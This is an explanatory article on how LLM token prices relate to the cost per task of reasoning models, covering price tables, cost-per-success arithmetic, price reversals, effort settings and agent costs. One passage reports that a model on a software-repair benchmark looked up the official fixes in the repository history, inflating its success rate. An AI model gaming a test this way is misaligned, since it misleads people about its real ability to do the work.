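# Token prices and the cost per task of reasoning models

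## What a token costs and what a task costs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for their large language models by the token. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, either a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* page equates one token with about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Token prices have fallen a long way since 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic cut theirs several times between July and November 2026. Many customers still pay more than they did before. Vercel, for example, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. The average cost per token there fell to 43.3% of its April level by October 2026, while total spending rose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

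People therefore disagree about whether AI has become cheaper to use, partly because they disagree about whether to measure cost per token or per task. Customers pay for tokens but want a finished task, such as a corrected program or an answered question. The number of tokens used per task has changed a great deal since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

### What developers bill for

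Developers list at least two prices, both per million tokens. The input price applies to the text a customer sends, and the output price applies to the text the model generates. Output costs roughly five to six times as much as input at the three largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

A third price covers cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse. Anthropic usually charges a tenth of the input price for it. The discount matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, because an agent has to process the whole conversation so far again at every step. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with its model Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million, for a total of 62.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come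 from the cache, the total falls to 44.5 cents.

A chat model of GPT-4's generation began its reply at once, so customers paid for roughly the text they could read. A reasoning model first generates reasoning tokens, in which it works towards an answer, and the customer often sees none of them. *LLM API Pricing 2026* (Laurent, 2026) documents from the developers' own manuals that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bill these tokens as output. A customer can therefore pay for thousands of tokens to get a two-sentence reply. Google shows the customer a summary of the reasoning but charges for its full length.

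Customers can partly control this by setting the reasoning effort, which ranges from low to max on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's rate card for business customers, higher effort doesn't change the price per token, but it can change the number of tokens and therefore the total cost.

Some customers also pay more or less than the list price. OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for batch work, where results can arrive later, and double for faster service. Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts with large customers. The effective price is the average buyers pay after these adjustments, and it changes when they switch models as well as when a developer changes its list prices. Vercel's 43.3% figure is based on effective prices.

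The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has used a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. Opus 4.7 had the same list price as Opus 4.5, $5 for input and $25 for output, so the same text could cost up to 35% more.

### From the token to the task

The bill for one try at a task is simple arithmetic:

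**Cost per attempt = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens**

Reasoning tokens go into the output term. Where there is cached input, it adds a third term at its own price.

Attempts can fail, and a customer who needs the task done has to pay for the failures too:

**Cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a customer who keeps trying until one works needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The average cost of a success is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by *p*, which researchers call cost-of-pass.

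Consider an invented example that ignores input costs. An old model charges $10 per million output tokens, uses 1,000 tokens on a task and succeeds 40% of the time. A new model charges $2 per million, uses 10,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. The new model's token price is 80% lower, but each attempt costs 2 cents instead of 1. Its average cost per success is slightly lower, at about 2.2 cents compared with 2.5.

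| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Cost per success | $0.025 | about $0.022 |

The token price has fallen fivefold, but the cost per attempt has doubled. This is a price reversal, in which the model with the lower list price costs more to run on the same work. The cost per success has fallen slightly, but it would have risen if the new model had succeeded less than 80% of the time.

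The second formula assumes that retries are independent, with the same chance of success each time, and that the customer can recognise a failure at no cost. Both assumptions often fail in real work. A model that always solves 40% of a set of tasks and never solves the rest also has a 40% success rate, but no number of retries will finish the harder tasks. Checking is nearly free for a program with good automatic tests, but not for a legal memo that a lawyer must read. If checking each attempt in the example costs $1, the old model costs about $2.53 per success and the new one $1.13, and the price of tokens matters far less than reliability.

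### Frontier list prices since 2023

The table gives list prices for frontier models, the most capable available at the time, and for DeepSeek-R1, a low-priced rival. The latest figures come from the developers' pages, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Most of the early figures come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices from 2020 to 2026, and *Prices Tumble*, an article on the 2024 price war. The GPT-5 price and the later o3 price come from the price-tracking site *OpenAI API Pricing*. The table has two gaps because Du's price history records only input prices.

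| Date | Model | Input, $ per million | Output, $ per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 30 | 60 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 15 | 60 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | – |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 75 | 150 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | 150 | 600 |
| April 2025 | o3 at launch | 10 | – |
| June 2025 | o3 after price cut | 2 | 8 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14 |
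| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 |

These token prices have not fallen steadily. They spiked in early 2025, when OpenAI sold o1-pro at ten times the price of o1, and dropped to a low with GPT-5. They rose again with GPT-6 Astra, which cost eight times as much as GPT-5 for input and five times as much for output. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price is about a quarter of GPT-4's, but its output price, which also applies to reasoning tokens, is two thirds of GPT-4's.

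Anthropic's top price has also fallen and then risen. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75, Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25, and Fable 5 was then placed above the Opus line at double the price. Google's price rose from $1.25 and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Prices for less expensive models mostly fell. Du puts the median input price at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. Much of that decline came from the arrival of new cheap models, and some product lines became more expensive. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.075 for input in 2024, while the far more capable Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.50 in 2026, twenty times as much.

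The latest round of price cuts reached almost every tier. OpenAI began it on July 30, 2026, by cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of Terra, its middle model, by 20%. On August 10, Anthropic cancelled an increase it had announced for Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens. Both companies released cheaper models on September 22 and lowered their top price by a fifth in November. The next table lists prices for four product lines before the cuts and in November, in dollars per million tokens for input, output and cached input.

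| Product line | June–July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable (5, then 5.2) | 10 / 50 / 1.00 | 8 / 40 / 0.20 |
| Claude Opus (5, then 5.5) | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| GPT Sol (5.6, then 6.2) | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| GPT Luna (5.6, then 6) | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |

Sol, OpenAI's flagship in June, cost $5 for input. By November its successor cost $2, but OpenAI had put a more capable model, Astra, above it. Over those months, the input price fell for models sold under the Sol name but rose for OpenAI's most capable model.

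The price cut for cached input may matter more to heavy users than the other cuts. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens, which seems too high, though it may be right as a share of the number of tokens. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs around 40% less to run than Opus 5. Input and output prices fell 20% and the cached input price fell 60%, so a customer whose token counts stayed the same would save 40% if cached input had been half of the bill.

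### Why frontier tokens cost what they do

Developers do not publish what it costs them to serve a token, so every explanation of frontier prices rests on partial evidence.

Model size is the most natural explanation for differences in token price, since a larger model of the same design does more computation for each token. GPT-4.5, whose price stood out in early 2025, took an estimated 115 times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, according to Du's figures. But OpenAI does not disclose its models' sizes, and the general relationship is loose. Across 18 models, Du finds that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher token price. That result is borderline statistically significant, and the figure falls to 0.13% once the regression accounts for differences between vendors. Anthropic's statement at the launch of Opus 5.5 is better evidence because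 it is direct, although it comes from the seller. The company said that the model takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this.

Scarce computing capacity would also keep prices up, but it remains conjecture that scarcity explains the level of frontier prices. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra for customers who can wait two hours for background work and 40% off for those who can wait eight. These discounts fit the scarcity explanation because they help a firm fill idle machines outside busy periods. But a firm with no shortage would offer the same discounts to charge impatient customers more.

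The investor Tunguz argued in the first half of 2026 that developers cut prices when cash is plentiful and raise them when it is tight. He thought cash was then tight for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but within months all three had cut or frozen prices.

Pricing power, the ability to charge well above cost, is hard to observe directly, but the price cuts of 2026 give some hints. OpenAI attributed its July cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that run on its chips, helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together those gains would justify a price cut of about 30%, but Luna's price fell by 80%. Further improvements, which OpenAI mentions without giving figures, may explain some of the gap, and competition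 very probably explains some too. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek had been selling one, V4 Flash, at $0.14 and $0.28 since April. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-spending company Ramp, told Nolan in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was eroding their ability to profit.

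DeepSeek had similarly cut the price of reasoning a year and a half earlier. Du calculates a "reasoning premium" for each quarter by dividing the average input price of reasoning models by that of other models. The premium was 83 in the third quarter of 2024, when o1-preview appeared, and 19 in the next. Then DeepSeek-R1 launched at $0.55, 96% below o1's $15, and the premium fell to 0.51. It rose to 23 in the second quarter of 2025, when o3 launched.

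The study's main result on reasoning is the average of these four figures, 31.5, which overstates the markup. Each quarter's figure is based on a single reasoning model, and the comparison group consists mostly of small, cheap models. When o1-preview came out at $15 for input and $60 for output, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model, cost $2.50 and $10, so o1-preview cost six times as much.

Du concludes that the premium reflected market power rather than cost, arguing that no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 per million tokens if it were inherently expensive. R1's price shows that a reasoning model can be sold for less than $15, but not what o1 cost OpenAI to serve or whether DeepSeek made a profit. Du's paper also gives a cost-based reason for DeepSeek's low price. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make it up) for each token,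 so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation that using all of them would take.

The sequence of prices is well documented. OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, in the same month as R1, at $1.10 and $4.40 per million input and output tokens. By June 2025 it had cut o3 to $2 and $8, which made a leading reasoning model cheaper per token than GPT-4o. Since then, the charge for extra reasoning has moved from the price per token to the number of tokens. In 2025, o1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1. GPT-6 Astra Pro, released in September 2026, has the same token price as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, warns that a typical request costs several times more because the pro mode uses far more reasoning tokens.

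## Why the number of tokens per task differs and has grown

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, pays for the tokens those tests use. By April 2025 it had spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 testing more than 80 others, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, or roughly $430 for each reasoning model and $30 for each of the others. OpenAI's o1 generated more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), eight times as many as GPT-4o, and its price per output token was six times as high. Testing o1 cost $2,767, compared with $109 for GPT-4o.

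Artificial Analysis now publishes an average cost per task for its Intelligence Index, a group of benchmarks. In September, it put this cost at $3.76 for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic kept Fable 5's input and output prices for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which saved about $1.40 per task. But Fable 5.1 generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, so the average task still cost 20% more.

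These are costs per attempt. Artificial Analysis explained in June 2026 that it divides a model's total bill by the number of tasks, whether or not the model solved them. The cost per task also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. By November the index had a new set of nine benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Fable 5.1* listed the same model with a score of 50 instead of 66 and a cost of $10.85 per task, presumably because the new tasks are longer and harder.

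Token prices still explain much of the difference in cost per task between models. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced a chart from the older index that shows DeepSeek V4 Flash scoring 50 at about $0.028 per task, less than a hundredth of Fable 5's cost. V4 Flash's output price was also less than a hundredth of Fable 5's.

### How a cheaper token leads to a larger bill

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the model with the lower list price costs more to use. The May revision compares eight models on 12 tasks and finds such reversals in 32% of the comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks. The first version, from March, covered nine tasks, none of them agentic, and found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%).

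One example in the March version is a probability question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both models answered it correctly.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Total output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Output price per million | $14 | $3 |
| Output cost | $0.014 | $0.037 |

The paper's text says that GPT-5.2 used 562 reasoning tokens, but the paper's figure shows that number as the length of the answer. GPT-5.2's output price is 4.7 times Gemini's, so Gemini costs more whenever it uses more than 4.7 times as many output tokens, and here it used 12 times as many.

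That question is not typical of the AIME. Over all 60 AIME questions in the study, Gemini 3 Flash used about 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.2 but cost about half as much ($3.13 compared with $6.19). The reversal between these two models was largest on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where Gemini used 40 times as many reasoning tokens and cost $219, compared with $35 for GPT-5.2.

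Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with reasoning tokens priced at zero to find out how far those tokens explain the reversals. The average number of reversals per task fell by 70%, from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs of models. The correlation between the ranking by list price and the ranking by actual cost, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.563 to 0.873. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Without ties, it equals one minus twice the share of reversed pairs, so the higher correlation is not separate evidence from the drop in reversals.

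This test rules out prompts and visible answers as the source of most reversals. Because it is an accounting exercise, it can't show how long the answers would have been if the models had not reasoned first. The May revision uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each factor with its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. It attributes the differences in cost mainly to reasoning tokens and, for agents, to the number of turns. One model may use ten times as many reasoning tokens or turns as another on the same query.

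The study defines list price as the input price plus the output price, which is a crude measure when output makes up most of the bill. Among the 55 reversals in the March version, this choice matters only for the nine between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher input price but the lower output price, so a customer who looked mainly at output prices would also have expected Gemini to be cheaper.

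Claude Haiku 4.5 is a bigger problem. According to the appendix, it ran without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning, and it generated almost no reasoning tokens. The study's most extreme reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro, therefore compares a model that reasoned with one that didn't. Haiku is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals in the cost tables. Leaving it out would reduce the rate to 30 in 189 comparisons, or 16%, and the largest gap to ninefold, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The revision repeats the 28-fold figure, so its 32% reversal rate probably includes some Haiku comparisons too.

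Chen and colleagues also compare bills without dividing by the success rate, even though a model with a larger bill may have solved more problems. They ran each model at only one effort setting, and a lower setting might have removed some reversals. Reversals also appear outside their data. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Artificial Analysis found Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to test than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

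Even for a single model and prompt, the token count is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues ran each AIME question six times on three models, using identical prompts. For the average question, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini. This variation matters when pricing a single query but largely averages out over thousands.

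### Reasoning effort

Developers implement the reasoning-effort setting in different ways. Alibaba's Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a token budget, while Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling with a per-token penalty that depended on the effort level. The setting can greatly change token use. Claude Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 143.7 million at the maximum, and its score rose from 58 to 66. The step from the second-highest setting to the highest added the least, one point, and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

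*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analysed 151 runs of models on seven benchmarks. In the runs with reasoning, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of total cost. The runs used single questions with short prompts, so the share would be lower for agents. Reasoning helped most in competition mathematics and programming, where each step depends on the one before, and least in tests of recall.

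Higher effort settings often added little accuracy. Moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort raised its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on the same test when it went from high to maximum effort. That loss is only three or four questions, so it is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. The evidence that gains shrink at the highest effort settings is better, because the pattern recurs across model families.

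*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) mainly compares Claude Sonnet 5 at an explicit high effort setting with Sonnet 5 at its default, which Anthropic's documentation also describes as high, so the main experiment is not a direct test of effort. The explicit setting cost 8.0 cents per call and the default 7.0 cents, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Moon also compared low and high effort on GPT-5.4-mini, but with only five questions. Both settings got four right, and high effort cost four times as much.

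*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It compares the cost of running eight models at several effort settings on two sets of questions and two sets of agent tasks, counting only tasks that a model solved at every setting. Low effort was enough for these tasks, so any further spending was wasted. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. In a more typical case, the average cost of GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

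Some of that money went toward looking up existing fixes. The software's history contained the official fix, and Sol looked it up on 75% of tasks at extra-high effort but on only 16% at low effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. A benchmark with such a leak will overstate how much higher effort improves a model's ability to solve the tasks.

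They propose starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if a check fails. Compared with always using the highest setting, this saved a median of 15.5% on the corrected software benchmark and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond, with at least as many successes. On the agent tasks, however, only the retry policy gets a second attempt. The policy also requires a reliable check, which many customers don't have.

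### Agents and the growing context

An agent's bill also grows because each tool call, such as opening a file or running a test, lengthens the conversation that the model reprocesses at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes a total of 420,000 input tokens over 20 steps and 1.64 million over 40, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the input.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models four times each on 500 software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code, and most of those tokens were input. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap persisted on the 230 problems that all eight models solved. The less efficient models opened and edited more files, and about half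 of those actions repeated earlier ones on the same file.

Tokens spent on failed attempts also add to the cost per success. On the 100 problems that no model solved, Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. The models probably kept working on the unsolved problems because they had no reliable way to detect that they could not solve them.

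Caching makes the repeated input far less expensive than one would expect from the token counts. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, recorded 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five programming tasks and broke down both the token counts and the cost by token type.

| | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, low effort | 89.9% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost, low effort | 26.8% | 19.6% | 53.6% |
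| Share of tokens, maximum effort | 94.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Share of cost, maximum effort | 37.6% | 12.3% | 50.0% |

Other agents have a similar mix of tokens. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), cached text made up 94.1% of the input to coding agents running on GPT-5.4. Woolf's estimate for cached input is therefore much closer to cached input's share of the tokens than to its share of the cost. The split varies with prices and models. For GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, Sun and colleagues found that all input made up $0.17 of a $0.27 bill.

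Higher reasoning effort can add steps to a task as well as make each step longer. Sol averaged 14.7 model calls per solved repair at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high effort. Switching reasoning off can also add steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it needed 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, apparently because a little planning saved many steps. Running without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as running at low effort.

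Newer models have also tended to work for longer. Artificial Analysis reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 averaged 103 turns per task at maximum effort on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, averaged 55. At that setting, Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Fable 5, which had twice the token price, cost $22.30 per task and scored lower.

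The cost of a task also depends on how the customer describes it. When Smékal cut a full specification down to a short account of what the user wanted, the cost rose by about 30% on average, with increases ranging from 13% to 115% across the five tasks.

### When a higher price or more reasoning pays

Better models do not always use more tokens. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which at high effort scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer tokens. Output tokens cost $25 per million for Opus 4.5 and $15 per million for Sonnet 4.5. If the 48% applies to output tokens, Opus's total output cost was about 13% lower despite its higher price per token.

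Opus 4.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to complete the Intelligence Index, but it cost more. It used 48 million tokens at a total cost of $1,498, compared with 81 million and $859 for GPT-5.1 and 92 million and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro.

A larger bill can also be worth paying if it prevents mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared three reasoning models with three others on 500 hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times more per query but made far fewer errors. To weigh the two, Zellinger and Thomson put a price on each error and added the expected cost of errors to the bill. Reasoning then pays when an error costs more than this:

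**Break-even error price = extra cost per query ÷ reduction in error rate**

The paper's result is $0.01 in the abstract and conclusion but $0.20 in the experiment section and its graph. The higher value is more plausible, because the paper puts the cost of a query at 1 to 10 cents even for leading reasoning models, and the break-even price must be higher than the extra cost per query unless reasoning eliminates an error on every question. Even $0.20 is very little, since a mistake that makes a worker redo five minutes of work costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

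Counting waiting time raises the error cost above which a reasoning model is worth using. When Zellinger and Thomson charged up to $5 for each minute of delay, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour and found that it made up over 80% of the total cost of GPT-5.6 Terra on a set of computer tasks. That assumes the user does nothing else while waiting, which is unlikely when an agent works in the background.

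The same formula applies to a choice between two reasoning models. In Moon's tests at default settings, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 28 of 30 AIME questions correctly at 2.3 cents per question, and Claude Fable 5 answered all 30 at 21.6 cents per question. Fable's cost per correct answer was almost nine times as high, but it would still have been the cheaper choice overall for anyone who loses more than about $2.90 from a wrong answer. That threshold is very uncertain because it depends on a difference of only two questions.

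## How the cost of a task has changed over time

The cost of reaching a given result has fallen very quickly. Matching a strong science score from early 2025 now costs a small fraction of a cent per question. But the cost per task of using the best model available has mostly risen.

Both trends follow from how developers improve their models. Once a model has reached a given score, developers find ways to match it with a smaller model, fewer tokens or better chips. To set a new record, they often build a larger model and let it reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If the price of inference (running a trained model) falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

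### The cost of matching an old result

The best-known early estimates track the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a set score. In 2024, the venture capital firm a16z estimated that this price was falling about tenfold a year. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

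These estimates leave out the number of tokens per task. The omission mattered little for chat models but matters a great deal for reasoning models. a16z excluded results in which models wrote out their reasoning. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain concedes that the institute's 2025 estimate does not account for reasoning models. He adds that the estimate is probably also unusually vulnerable to contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data. A small, cheap model can then reach an old score without the ability the score once indicated.

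Gundlach and colleagues corrected for token use by pricing whole benchmarks. They took the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived pages of Artificial Analysis. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this regression to each benchmark separately:

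**log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error**

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, score ÷ (1 − score). It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. The main sample contains only cost-efficient models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, cost-efficient models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
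|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.68 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The paper summarises the results for cost-efficient models as a 5- to 10-fold fall in the cost of a task each year. The data support this well for science and mathematics but not for software, where the estimate rests on 13 data points and the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to an increase of almost half. This uncertainty matters because software repair is the only one of the three that resembles the work agents do for paying customers.

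How quickly the cost of matching an old result falls also depends on how good that result was. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. A single yearly figure is therefore a poor guide to how the cost of any particular task has changed.

To find out why costs fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because many companies compete to host them. Among cost-efficient open-weight models, costs fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Dividing out hardware improvements leaves a decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). The figure depends heavily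 on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than they had allowed for better hardware alone.

### From 13-fold a year to 40%

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives a newer and larger estimate. It estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023. The report tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score at each date on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Unlike Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, this one measures the cost of answering the questions, so it reflects the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price per token.

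*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did so less than 18 months later for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop in cost. The essay dates o3 to January 31, 2025, which was the release date of the smaller o3-mini, so either the model or the date is probably wrong.

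Besides having cheap tokens, Luna must have reached the score with very little reasoning. Even at its reduced July price of $1.20 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most about 330 tokens.

The case is also far from typical, since it works out to a fall of about 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from a shrinking profit margin rather than a technical gain.

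Costs also fell at different rates in different subjects, by 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game puzzles. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Roodman and Bye say that the 13-fold rate goes back five years, but their benchmark measurements cover only about three, and they describe the earlier evidence as coarser.

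Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, arrives at a much slower decline. Instead of following the cheapest model, Zhu built a price index for the whole market, much as statistical agencies do for computers. The index joins 21,024 list prices to a capability scale that Zhu estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. A regression then separates the effect of capability on price from the effect of the date:

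**log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect + error**

The month effects show how the price of a token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Central estimates range from 29% to 59% a year with other methods of handling measurement error and with a capability scale that excludes six benchmarks with signs of contamination. Two of the six combinations of error method and capability scale are also compatible with no fall in price.

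Almost all of this decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Companies cut the prices of existing models by only 7% a year. Half of the decline occurred in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the index, and September, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. It ends just as OpenAI began the latest round of price cuts, so an index running to November would very probably show a faster decline.

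A 40% fall is a factor of about 1.7, far less than 13. Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that a cost-conscious customer would never choose. But that can't be the main reason, because most of the gap remains when Zhu tracks only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. Its price per token fell 37% a year for a middling level and 57%, or a factor of 2.3, for a high one.

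Much of the remaining gap probably comes from tokens per task, which Zhu's per-token index leaves out. In Denain's example from FrontierMath, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million to reach that score. Each of its tokens cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Judging by token prices alone, the score would seem to have become more expensive. As Zhu describes it, Roodman's method uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each score, so it captures such savings.

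Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results are too imprecise to show whether the price rose or fell. One version of the index rises, with an interval that runs from a fall of 46% a year to a more than fourfold increase, and another version falls. All of the intervals include no change, and Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from the paper's first version.

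The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's study. Zhu therefore says that these data cannot test the 13-fold figure. They also don't show whether the typical model on sale has become cheaper per task, which is a separate question from whether the cheapest adequate model has.

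Customers who need a fixed level of quality can expect savings closer to Roodman's estimate if they switch to the cheapest model and lowest effort setting that provide it. Customers who stay with one model save only as much as the developer cuts its price, which was very little before July 2026.

### The cost of the best result

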